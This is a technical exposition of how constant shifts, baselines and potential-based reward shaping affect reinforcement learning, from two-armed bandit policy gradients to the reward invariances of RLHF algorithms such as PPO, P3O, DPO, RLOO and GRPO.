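The simplest case adds the same number to every reward, without a potential. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this in deep Q-learning in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. As in tabular Q-learning, a positive shift makes the network's initial values too low relative to its targets, and a negative shift makes them too high.

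The first demonstration was a maze with a single reward of 1 at the far corner. Tabular Q-learning with a negative shift learned to reach the goal faster than both Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and a count-based method, which gives the agent a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. The first-update condition explains this result. When Q_init is zero and every step has a negative reward, an action's value falls below those of the untried actions as soon as the learner takes it, so a greedy learner keeps moving on to new actions. The agent receives a count-based bonus only after visiting a state, whereas the shift makes an untried action preferable before the agent has taken it.

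The same reasoning explains a difficulty with Random Network Distillation, an exploration method that adds a reward bonus in unfamiliar states, which it identifies by how badly one network predicts another's output. The bonus is never negative, so if a learner's value estimates start near zero, it raises the estimates for actions the agent has already taken above those for untried actions. Sun and colleagues found that the method worked poorly with value-based learners in its original form and much better after they subtracted a constant from the reward.

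A positive shift is useful when exploration is impossible. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed log of transitions it did not collect, and it often overestimates the value of actions missing from that log. A positive shift raises the values of logged actions and leaves the others low, so the learner stays close to the actions it has evidence for. Sun and colleagues report that this improved several existing offline algorithms.

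Müller and Kudenko point out that the argument that adding a constant to every reward preserves the optimal policy leaves out terminal states, so it does not cover episodic tasks. In a maze with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, adding 0.1 to every reward makes wandering forever worth 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the best policy is never to finish. In Cart Pole, subtracting 2 from every reward turns each step into a loss of 1, so the best policy is to drop the pole at once. A negative shift was safe in the maze because the only way to end an episode early was to reach the goal. When a constant shift improves or harms learning in an episodic task, it is therefore necessary to check whether the shift changed exploration or the task itself.

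### A two-armed bandit

Even a bandit can show how adding a constant to the reward affects policy gradients. A bandit is a task with one state and one-step episodes. The learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward. Much of language-model fine-tuning has the same one-step form.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) analyses a bandit with two arms, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. The policy has one parameter θ and picks the better arm with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). As in the one-step task of the previous section, adding 1 to both rewards is potential-based shaping, here with Φ = −1 in the starting state. It has the same effect as a baseline of −1.

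The learner follows the natural policy gradient, which divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a change in θ alters the action probabilities. Here the Fisher information is p(1 − p). When the policy picks one arm almost every time, a change in θ barely alters the probabilities, so the division makes the step larger to compensate. The exact gradient of the expected reward is also p(1 − p), so the exact natural gradient is 1 at every θ, which makes learning much faster than with the exact ordinary gradient.

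A learner that samples one arm at a time has to estimate the difference between the two arms' expected rewards. If p is the probability of sampling the better arm and r is the reward received, the estimate is r/p after the better arm and −r/(1 − p) after the worse one. The next table gives the resulting steps for three versions of the rewards at θ = −1, where p is 0.269.

| Rewards (better, worse) | Step after the better arm | Step after the worse arm | Expected step |
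| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0 | 3.72 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 7.44 | −1.37 | 1 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1 |

Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the expected step at 1. For rewards r₁ and r₂, the expected step is p × r₁/p − (1 − p) × r₂/(1 − p) = r₁ − r₂, so the constant cancels. But the constant does change the individual steps. Drawing the worse arm has no effect when the rewards are 1 and 0, but when they are 2 and 1, it lowers θ and makes the worse arm more likely next time.

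To work out how often this goes wrong, suppose the step size is 1. For the learner with rewards of 2 and 1, each draw of the worse arm changes θ to θ − 1/(1 − p). The third column below gives the chance of drawing the worse arm on each try, given that all earlier tries drew it too. The product of these chances is the probability that the learner still hasn't tried the better arm.

| Try | θ before the try | Chance of the worse arm | Better arm still untried, rewards 2 and 1 | Better arm still untried, rewards 1 and 0 |
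| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | −2.37 | 0.914 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| 3 | −3.46 | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.391 |
| 4 | −4.49 | 0.989 | 0.641 | 0.286 |
| 5 | −5.50 | 0.996 | 0.638 | 0.209 |
| Limit | | | 0.637 | 0 |

With rewards of 2 and 1 and a starting θ of −1, the learner never tries the better arm in about 64% of runs, however long training lasts. The same calculation gives 41% for an even starting policy (θ = 0). With rewards of 1 and 0, θ stays at −1 until the learner draws the better arm, which it eventually does with probability 1.

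Chung and colleagues proved that this can happen for every negative baseline and every fixed step size, from any starting point. They also ran the bandit 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse arm. Larger steps also made the policy settle on a single arm sooner.

### Why the equal average does not help

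Both learners have the same expected step at every θ, yet one of them usually fails because the equality depends on events that almost never happen. Suppose the learner with rewards of 2 and 1 has drifted down to θ = −20. Its chance of drawing the better arm is about two in a billion, but doing so would raise θ by about 970 million. This possible jump contributes 2 to the expected step, and the near-certain small step down contributes −1. The total is 1, the same as for the other learner, but the jump would take hundreds of millions of draws at that θ to occur, and θ keeps falling in the meantime.

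The learner can also draw the better arm on its first try, which raises θ to 6.4 and makes the policy pick that arm 99.8% of the time. A single draw of the worse arm would then lower θ by about 625, and the policy would almost never pick the better arm again.

An optimiser with the exact gradient would take steps of 1 in every case and always succeed. The invariance of the exact policy gradient, derived in the previous section, therefore does not protect a learner that samples its own data.

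### Committal behaviour

Practitioners usually justify baselines by their effect on variance. A good baseline makes the gradient estimates less noisy, and less noise should mean faster learning. In the two-armed bandit, the variance of the estimated step is

(1 − p − b)² / (p(1 − p)),

where b is the baseline. It is zero at b = 1 − p, and both arms then give a step of exactly 1. One might conclude that b = −1 fails simply because it is noisy.

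Chung and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing baselines that give equal variance. The variance depends only on the distance from the best baseline, so baselines equally far above and below it give the same variance. At θ = −1, the best baseline is 0.731, and the baselines −1 and 2.462 are each 1.731 away from it. Drawing either arm makes that arm more likely under the lower baseline and less likely under the higher one.

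They call the first pattern committal behaviour, because the policy quickly commits to the actions it has already taken, whatever their quality. With a high baseline, the learner keeps trying alternatives. In the two-armed bandit, they proved that a baseline more than 1 below the minimum-variance one can leave the learner stuck on the worse arm. Baselines less than 1 above or below it lead to the better arm. With a baseline more than 1 above it, θ eventually exceeds any given level, though the proof does not show that θ stays above that level. They could not settle what happens at exactly 1 below, where some simulated runs seemed to get stuck.

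Reducing the variance can even do harm. Consider three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a policy that starts out choosing evenly. The minimum-variance baseline is then about 0.57, below 0.7, so drawing the second-best arm makes the policy more likely to choose it again. As that arm's probability grows, the baseline falls towards 0.5, so the reinforcement continues. Chung and colleagues proved that the learner has a positive chance of choosing the second-best arm forever. Shaping the rewards by subtracting a fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1, such as 0.8, guarantees that the learner ends on the best arm, even though its estimates are noisier, because only the best arm then has a positive reward.

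One experiment used a very unfavourable starting policy, which had only a 0.6% chance of choosing the best arm. Each baseline was tested in 15 runs. With the minimum-variance baseline, and with a baseline 0.5 below it, some runs ended on the second-best arm. With a baseline 0.5 above it, which has the same variance as the one below, all 15 runs reached the best arm. The minimum-variance baseline did very well from a starting policy that gave each arm the same probability, so the proven risk of failure there must be small.

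### Tasks with many states

Gupta and colleagues showed that in longer tasks, the potential of a state acts as a baseline for the actions taken there. A low potential should therefore encourage committal behaviour, and a high one should discourage it. Chung and colleagues could not extend their proofs to many states, but they ran experiments on the corresponding baselines.

One experiment used a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room, the two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contains a goal worth 1, which remains the best after discounting. The natural-gradient learner received exact Q-values, so the noise came only from the states and actions it sampled. Over 50 runs, policies trained with lower baselines lost their randomness sooner. With the baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy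 that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to better returns, but those policies stayed partly random and fell short of the optimum.

The ordinary policy gradient gave less consistent results. On a 5-by-5 grid with a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a more distant one worth 1, lower baselines made learning faster but more often led to a suboptimal policy. In the four rooms, raising or lowering the baseline by the same amount as before made little difference. When the researchers scaled the change to match the size of the updates, higher baselines kept the policy more random and lowered its returns. Chung and colleagues say they do not fully understand the difference between the two methods. A high enough baseline also adds noise, so these results do not show that a higher baseline is always better.

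### How quickly an untried action disappears

A learner that keeps drawing one arm will eventually try another if the probability of drawing the others shrinks slowly enough. Let q_t be the total probability of the other arms on try t. The chance of never drawing any of them is the product of the factors 1 − q_t, which is zero if the q_t sum to infinity and positive if their sum is finite. The borderline case is a decline in proportion to 1/t, where the sum is only just infinite. In the bandit with rewards of 2 and 1, q_t falls exponentially, much faster than 1/t.

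The ordinary policy gradient eventually tries the better arm. It lacks the division by p(1 − p), so its steps shrink as the policy becomes certain. With rewards of 2 and 1 and a step size of 1, drawing the worse arm lowers θ by only p. If θ again starts at −1, the chance that the better arm is still untried is about 2% after 100 draws, and it continues to fall towards zero. Chung and colleagues proved that, with suitably decreasing step sizes, the ordinary gradient finds the better of two arms whatever the baseline.

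Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) strengthened this result in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proving that the method also reaches the best arm with a constant step size and that its shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The reason is again that the updates cannot reduce an action's probability faster than 1/t, so the learner tries every action infinitely often. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the guarantee of reaching the best arm to every constant step size.

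A constant shift cannot permanently trap the ordinary gradient method in a bandit, but it can still change the result of a run with a fixed budget. Chung and colleagues tested this method on a three-armed bandit, starting from an even policy. Some runs with a low baseline had not reached the best arm when training stopped, while all runs with the other baselines had reached it.

### Two remedies for the natural gradient

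When the policy that the learner updates also chooses its actions, each update affects the data used for later updates, which creates a vicious circle. Off-policy sampling breaks the circle by using a separate behaviour policy to choose the actions. The update then divides each reward by the behaviour policy's probability of choosing that action, a correction known as importance sampling.

Suppose the behaviour policy in the shifted bandit picks an arm by tossing a coin, and each arm has its own parameter. The better arm's parameter rises by 2/0.5 = 4 on half the tries, and the worse arm's by 1/0.5 = 2 on the other half. On average, they rise by 2 and 1 per try, so the gap between them grows by 1. Without the shift, they would rise by 1 and 0, so the gap would still grow by 1. The policy depends only on the gap, and no step is larger than 4, so actual runs stay close to the average.

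Chung and colleagues proved that this works for any bounded baseline and any number of arms, provided there is a single best arm and the rewards are bounded. The behaviour policy may become less random over time, as long as its smallest action probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. The drawback is that the learner has to keep choosing inferior actions throughout training.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, also stops the policy from committing too early. But Chung and colleagues note that the bonus prevents the policy from fully converging to the optimum, so it changes the final policy as well as how training reaches it.

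The most common baseline in practice is the state value, which in a bandit is the policy's expected reward. In the two-armed bandit, this is p with the original rewards and p + 1 with the shifted rewards, so subtracting it removes the shift. θ then rises whichever arm the learner draws, by (1 − p)/p for the better arm and by p/(1 − p) for the worse arm.

This protection depends on knowing the value. A critic that starts at zero and has not yet learned about the shift subtracts nothing, and training with nothing subtracted fails in 64% of runs. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) leaves open how well the method works with an estimated value.

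That paper proves that, with exact values, the natural gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1 and the expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t. When rewards are noisy, the proof also requires a step size that adapts to the current policy. The result extends to tasks with many states if the learner has exact Q-values and every state has some chance of being the starting state.

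The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the value baseline, so lower variance cannot explain why learning succeeds with the baseline and can fail without it. The baseline makes the learner commit less aggressively to one arm. With it, the update depends on the difference between the drawn arm's reward and the policy's expected reward, which shrinks towards zero as the policy concentrates on that arm. Even if the learner repeatedly draws the same inferior arm, the probability of the other arms falls no faster than 1/t.

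That is only just slow enough, and the policy can take a very long time to reach the best arm. In one simulation, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* used 20 arms with very noisy rewards. The best arm had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95, and the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second best. With the value baseline, the expected reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before the policy moved to the best arm. A run stopped after a million updates would have returned a policy still favouring the second-best arm.

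## Approximate values, clipped rewards and replayed data

According to *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), shaped policies converge to the same optimal policy as the unshaped one but differ during learning. That convergence assumes the learner can represent the optimal policy and its values. A table can, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so it may be unable to represent the optimal policy or its values.

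### States that share an action

The following example is an illustration. An episode lasts one step and starts in state A or state B with equal probability. The rewards are:

| | State A | State B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The optimal policy takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B. If the agent cannot tell the two states apart and has to take the same action in both, action 2 is the better choice.

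Multiplying the rewards in A by 5 leaves action 1 best in A and action 2 best in B, so the optimal policy does not change. But the average for action 1 rises to 2.5, while the average for action 2 stays at 1. The best shared action is now action 1, so even a perfect training procedure would return a different policy.

This happens because multiplying the rewards in one state preserves the optimal policy but not the ranking of suboptimal policies. A learner that cannot represent the optimal policy has to choose among the suboptimal ones.

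Potential-based shaping cannot cause this problem, because it preserves the order of all policies. For example, with potentials of 4 in A and 0 in B, action 1 gives −3 in A and 0 in B, while action 2 gives −4 in A and 2 in B. The averages are −1.5 and −1, so action 2's average is still 0.5 higher. Any other potential would also shift both averages equally.

### States that share a value estimate

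Potential-based shaping can still mislead a learner that ranks actions by their estimated values. In this second illustration, action a is worth 1 and action b is worth 0 in both of two states, X and Y. The potential is 0 in X and 10 in Y, which gives these shaped values:

| | State X | State Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action a | 1 | −9 |
| Action b | 0 | −10 |

Action a is better by 1 in each state. But suppose the learner has only one value estimate per action, which it uses in both states. If it minimises the squared error, each estimate will be the average of the shaped values in the data for that action. Suppose 90% of the data for a come from Y and 90% of the data for b come from X:

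- estimate for a: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −8
- estimate for b: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1

The learner picks b, which is worse in both states. Without shaping, it would estimate 1 for a and 0 for b, whatever the mix of data. With shaping and equal amounts of data from both states, the estimates are −4 for a and −5 for b, and the learner picks a.

Each estimate equals the action's true value minus the average potential Φ of the states in which the learner tried it. The differences between the estimates are therefore correct only if this average is the same for every action. In this example, the learner picks the wrong action if Y's share of the data is more than 10 percentage points higher for a than for b.

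A slightly richer model, in which each estimate is the sum of one number for the state and one for the action, could fit all four shaped values exactly. It would use 0 and −10 for the states and 1 and 0 for the actions. More generally, a linear model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features. If some choice of weights reproduces Φ for every action, the least-squares fit to the shaped values is the original fit minus Φ, whatever the mix of data. Keeping Φ outside the network as a fixed offset, as described earlier, has the same effect. An ordinary network may be able to represent the shift, but it has to learn it from data that differ between actions.

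A learner that chooses actions only by these two shared estimates cannot favour different actions in X and Y, so its data are balanced at any given moment. The imbalance can come from a log that another policy collected, or it can build up during training if the agent's preferred action and the states it visits change together.

### The size of the potential

If the potential of Y were 0.9 instead of 10, the learner would pick action a for any mix of data, because the average potentials for the two actions could differ by at most 0.9. Small potentials therefore limit this kind of error.

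*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends small potentials for a different reason. When an episode ends at the goal, shaping subtracts the previous state's potential from the goal reward, and the remainder should still be high enough to encourage the agent to return. With initial values of zero, a goal reward of 1 and no other rewards, this requires potentials between 0 and 1. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, follow this advice with a potential that a network learns during training. They squash the network's output to between 0 and 1 and multiply it by 0.9.

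Shaping may also make a network's task easier. With the potential that Adamczyk and colleagues used, η times the current value estimate, the learned value of an action after convergence is

Q(s,a) − η/(1 + η) × V(s),

where Q and V are the optimal values without shaping. With η = 2, two actions worth 100 and 99 get shaped values of about 33.3 and 32.3. The values fall by two thirds, but the gap between the actions stays the same. The network may find that gap easier to learn when the values around it are smaller. This is one possible explanation for the higher Atari scores described earlier, though the experiments do not isolate it.

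Scores more than doubled in 5 of the 40 games but fell in 6. Taking the potential from the current network worked much better than taking it from the delayed copy that DQN uses for its targets, although Adamczyk and colleagues had expected the delayed copy to give a more stable potential.

### Advantage estimates as shaped rewards

The critic in a policy-gradient method also has to absorb the potential. If V is the critic's estimate of the state value, the TD error

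δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

is a shaped reward with V as the potential. Generalised advantage estimation, the method from Schulman and colleagues' *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* mentioned earlier, estimates an action's advantage by adding up these errors with a discount of γλ:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, only the first error remains, so the estimate uses one observed reward and relies on the critic for the rest of the return. This reduces noise but makes the estimate sensitive to the critic's mistakes. At λ = 1, the critic has no effect on the average update, but the estimate includes the noise from all later rewards.

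Using an intermediate value of λ amounts to shaping the rewards with the critic and then discounting them more steeply. If the critic is exact, the first shaped reward captures an action's whole effect on the expected return. The later shaped rewards then average zero and add only noise, so the steeper discount does no harm. With γ = 0.99, rewards ordinarily stay relevant for roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. Adding λ = 0.95 shortens this to 1/(1 − γλ), or about 17 steps.

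The steeper discount causes bias when the critic is inexact. The value V(s_{t+1}) is added with weight γ in the first error and subtracted with weight γλ in the second, so γ(1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) remains in the sum.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the critic overestimates the state after an action by 10. This adds 9.9 to the action's estimated advantage at λ = 0, about 0.5 at λ = 0.95 and nothing at λ = 1. If the action is worse than the alternative by 1, it looks better by 8.9 at λ = 0 but still looks worse at λ = 0.95. An error in V(s_t), the value of the state where the agent chooses, is harmless on average because it affects all actions equally.

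A λ of 0.95 gives much less protection when the critic overestimates a whole region. If its estimate is too high by 10 in every state the agent visits after the action, the leftover terms add up to

10 × γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) ≈ 8.3.

This is almost as large as the error at λ = 0. A network can easily make such mistakes, since similar states share parameters.

Shaping the reward with a potential Φ has the same effect on δ_t as adding Φ to the critic's output. Once the critic has learned the shaped values exactly, its estimates are lower by Φ, and the two changes cancel. Before that, or if the network cannot represent Φ, the part that hasn't cancelled acts like an error in the critic. When λ is below 1, shaping can therefore change the average policy update as well as its noise.

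Schulman and colleagues treat the undiscounted total reward as the true objective and γ as a way to reduce noise. Relative to that objective, a γ below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic, whereas a λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate. If the discounted return is the objective, as in the invariance theorems, only the bias from λ remains.

In their experiments, accepting some bias usually gave better results. On a cart-pole balancing task with 21 runs per setting, the best results came from γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, with nine runs per setting, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. For a robot learning to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave about the same results. They found the bias at λ = 0 was too large.

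They also had to update the policy before the critic. If the critic first learned from the same batch of data, it could fit the observed rewards so closely that every TD error became zero, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

### Clipped rewards

In the examples so far, potential-based shaping left the optimal policy unchanged, but the learner could not represent or estimate what it needed. Ordinary training code can also break the theorem's conditions, and then the optimal policy itself may change.

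The standard Atari setup, which Adamczyk and colleagues used, clips rewards by replacing each one with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. Clipping can change the optimal policy even without shaping. For example, a route with a single reward of 10 is better than a route with two rewards of 1, but worse after clipping.

When a designer combines clipping with shaping, the order matters. If the software clips the original rewards and then adds the shaping term, the theorem still applies, but shaping preserves the optimal policy for the clipped rewards rather than the original ones. Adamczyk and colleagues' software used this order, clipping the rewards when they came from the game and adding the shaping term just before calculating the learning targets. All their Atari runs used clipping, so the results do not show how much clipping affected the benefit of shaping.

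If the software adds the shaping term and then clips the sum, the shaping rewards no longer cancel. Suppose an agent can go around a loop of four states with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, with no other rewards and no discounting. The shaping rewards for one lap are 1, 1, 1 and −3, which add up to zero. Clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 changes the last one to −1, so the agent gains 2 per lap and has a reason to go in circles, like the simulated bicycle.

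Replacing rewards with their signs can also turn a small penalty into a large one. With γ = 0.99, a step in the right direction, from a potential of 10 to one of 10.05, has a shaping reward of about −0.05. Taking the sign turns this into −1, the largest possible penalty.

### Running normalisation

Dividing every reward by a fixed positive number does not change which policies are optimal, but training software may divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which changes as new data arrive.

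Suppose a state has a potential of 10 and there is no discounting. The software divides rewards by 2 when the agent enters the state and by 4 when it leaves. The agent gains 5 on entering and loses only 2.5 on leaving, so passing through the state gives it a net gain of 2.5. This gain disappears once the running estimate settles, but by then it may already have affected what the agent learned and which data it collected.

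Some software also subtracts a running average from the rewards, which has the same risks in episodic tasks as any other constant shift. For example, Schulman and colleagues rewarded a two-legged walking robot for forward speed, penalized it slightly for effort and impact, and added a constant 0.2 per step. An episode ended if the robot fell. The constant was meant to encourage longer episodes, because the penalties alone might have taught the robot to end the episode as quickly as possible. Subtracting the average reward would cancel this constant.

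Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the combined reward can change the relative scale of the task reward and the shaping term. Within a single transition, both parts are divided by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The relative scale changes only between rewards that the software normalises at different times, such as an early shaping reward and a later goal reward. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two parts separately and, where appropriate, normalising them separately. Separate normalisation is safe with fixed divisors, because it only rescales the task reward and the potential. His review gives no measurements of how much normalisation matters in practice.

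### Time limits

Many training runs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the task could continue. The learner's treatment of the final state, s', then determines whether the earlier rule of zero potential at the end of an episode is correct.

Some software treats the time limit as a real ending and assigns no value to what would have come next. Other software adds the learner's value estimate for s', as if the episode had continued. Because the learner trains on shaped rewards, this estimate should already be lower by Φ(s'), which the usual shaping term adds back. If the shaping term used a potential of zero instead, Φ(s') would be subtracted but not added back. The table shows the resulting error in the learning target for the last step.

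| Treatment of the time limit | Usual potential in s' | Zero potential in s' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No value after the limit | too high by γΦ(s') | correct |
| Value estimate for s' added | correct | too low by γΦ(s') |

With a potential of 10 and γ = 0.99, the wrong combination causes an error of 9.9, which could outweigh a goal reward of 1.

In the robot tasks that Müller and Kudenko used in 2026, every episode ran for its full 500 or 280 steps, so a mistake of this kind would affect one transition in every episode. Their potential never exceeded 0.9, which would keep the error below 0.9. The agent received a reward of 1 for every step the target object was in its goal position.

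### Replayed data and changing potentials

DQN and many other methods store transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the potential changes during training, the stored shaping rewards go out of date. The software can keep the old rewards, recalculate them fully, or update only part of them.

The theorem no longer applies if the software updates only one of the two potentials in a shaping reward. Suppose the buffer contains transitions around a three-state loop, with no other rewards and no discounting, so the shaping rewards add up to zero. Later, the potential of each state rises by 1. If the software updates the potential of the state the agent enters but keeps the old potential of the state it leaves, each shaping reward rises by 1, and the agent appears to gain 3 per lap.

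Keeping the original rewards avoids this mismatch, but it can make an action look better or worse depending on when the learner tried it. Suppose two actions in the same state have no reward and lead to the same next state, whose potential is always 0. The learner tried the first action when the current state's potential was 0 and the second after it had risen to 10. The stored shaping rewards are 0 and −10, so the first action looks better by 10 even though the two are equally good. The problem resembles the example with states X and Y, except that the learner averages over different times instead of different states. It affects even a learner with a separate table entry for each state and action.

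If the software recalculates both potentials in every stored transition, all the data use the same potential, and the original theorem applies until the next change. But each change shifts the values the network has to learn. If the potential of a state rises by 2, the values of all its actions should fall by 2. Their ranking should stay the same, but it may change temporarily if the network adjusts some values faster than others. Bahrpeyma describes this as solving a sequence of different problems with fixed potentials.

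Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, or limiting how fast the potential can change. Emptying the buffer forces the learner to collect more data. He found no controlled study that compared these options. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also need to use the same potential function throughout the sum. Learners that train only on fresh data avoid the problem with stored data, but their learning targets still move when the potential changes.

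### A learned potential in robot tasks

In their 2026 experiments, Müller and Kudenko tested a changing potential on simulated robot arms. They showed pairs of images to a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, and asked it which image was closer to the goal. A separate network learned the potential from the answers. They trained the robot with soft actor-critic, a method that uses a replay buffer, and recalculated the stored shaping rewards after each update of the potential.

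Bahrpeyma points out that the published description is unclear about whether this recalculation updates both potentials in each transition. The natural reading is that it does. If so, the theorem for fixed potentials applies between updates, but the theorem for changing potentials, which Müller and Kudenko cite, does not apply to the replayed data.

In their main comparison, they trained robots on five tasks, with five runs per method. The shaped learner did better on all five than a learner with only the sparse goal reward. Adding the learned function directly to the reward, instead of using it as a potential, helped about as much as shaping on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three, where mistakes in the model's answers could lead to more reward for the wrong behaviour.

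The model's answers were 75% accurate for opening a microwave and 59% accurate for pressing a button, where shaping still led to a good policy faster than a hand-designed reward function. For opening a door, accuracy was 48.5%, slightly below the 49.5% that the model would have scored by always choosing the same position, and shaping improved learning only slightly.

To study accuracy directly, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave the right answer a chosen fraction of the time. They ran the door task 20 times at each level of accuracy. Learning became clearly faster once at least 60% of the answers were correct. When every answer was wrong, the potential encouraged the robot to avoid the goal, and at first it performed worse than the unshaped learner. But it still learned to open the door and eventually overtook the unshaped learner, possibly because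 the misleading rewards made it explore more.

This does not show that bad potentials are useful in general. The unshaped learner was a weak comparison, since in many runs it never happened to reach the goal and so learned nothing. The experiments also updated the replay buffer the same way throughout, so they do not show how much harm outdated shaping rewards would have caused.

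## Fine-tuning language models with equivalent rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses rewards based on people's judgements. People find it easier to compare two responses than to score one, so developers collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. They then train the language model (the policy) to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The training objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model's scores can be badly wrong for text unlike its training data.

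### What the comparisons leave open

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. If r(x,y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Adding any function of the prompt, δ(x), to the reward shifts both rewards in a comparison by the same amount, so the likelihood of the comparisons doesn't change. A reward model could give scores near −3 to all responses to one prompt and scores near 20 to all responses to another, and the gap would carry no information about quality. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a shift.

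The shift doesn't affect the best policy either. The policy stage maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. Here π_ref is the starting model. If the policy can take any form, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding δ(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(δ(x)/β), which cancels. If we treat a whole response as one action, the shift is potential-based shaping with Φ(x) = −δ(x). It therefore preserves the order of all policies, with or without the penalty.

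### Why PPO's updates change

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the default algorithm for RLHF, treats each token as an action. The reward model's score arrives with the last token, and PPO uses a critic and generalised advantage estimation to assign credit for it to the earlier ones.

Wu and colleagues proved that two PPO learners with equivalent rewards and the same initial critic can make different updates from the same batch of responses. The simplest case is a response of one token, whose estimated advantage is r(x,y) − V(x). If one learner's reward is higher by δ(x), its advantage is also higher by δ(x), because both learners start with the same V(x). In a longer response, the shift adds δ(x) to the advantage of the last token and (γλ)^k δ(x) to the advantage of the token k positions before it.

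For example, if δ(x) = 5, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the advantage rises by 5 for the last token, by 1.8 for the token 20 places earlier, and by 0.03 for the token 100 places earlier. The learner therefore becomes more likely to repeat the end of any response it samples, good or bad, as the bandit learner with a positive shift did.

The shift can also change the average update. Suppose the model can either end its response now or write 20 more tokens. The shift raises the current token's advantage by 5 if the model ends now, but by only 1.8 if it continues. Until the critic has learned δ(x), a positive shift therefore favours short responses and a negative shift favours long ones. This bias disappears at λ = 1.

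When γ = 1, raising the critic's output by δ(x) throughout the response would remove the difference, which is Wiewiora's equivalence again. In practice, the critic has to learn a separate offset for each prompt, and the comparisons do not determine these offsets.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The shift also disappears if the algorithm compares each response with another response to the same prompt. Wu and colleagues start from the usual policy gradient, whose baseline is the policy's expected reward, and replace that baseline with the reward of a second sampled response. Averaging over the two orders of the pair gives the update

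½ [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] ∇[log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)].

The shift cancels within every pair, so equivalent rewards give identical updates. If the random numbers are also the same, the whole training run is identical too. The P3O algorithm adds limits on how far each update can move the policy.

The experiments with P3O covered summarising forum posts and answering questions, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters. On the question-answering task, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how much the invariance helped, because P3O also differs from PPO in having no critic and treating each response as a single action.

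Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the same cancellation. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. DPO can therefore express the likelihood of the comparisons in terms of the policy and fit the policy directly, without a reward model. In an online version, a reward model labels pairs of new responses, preferring y₁ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). Adding a term to r that depends only on the prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

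Other algorithms sample a larger group of responses to each prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average reward of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the two subtractions differ only by a constant factor. In a group of G responses, the reward minus the group average is (G − 1)/G times the reward minus the average of the others. Either subtraction removes δ(x) exactly, without learning a baseline.

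The table shows how each method's reward-based update responds to two changes in the rewards for a prompt, leaving the KL penalty aside.

| Method | What it does with a reward | Adding δ(x) | Multiplying by c > 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | subtracts the critic's estimate | changes the update until the critic adapts | changes the update |
| P3O | subtracts the reward of a second response | no effect | multiplies the update by c |
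| Online DPO | turns the difference between two rewards into a label | no effect | changes the label probabilities |
| RLOO | subtracts the average of the other responses | no effect | multiplies the update by c |
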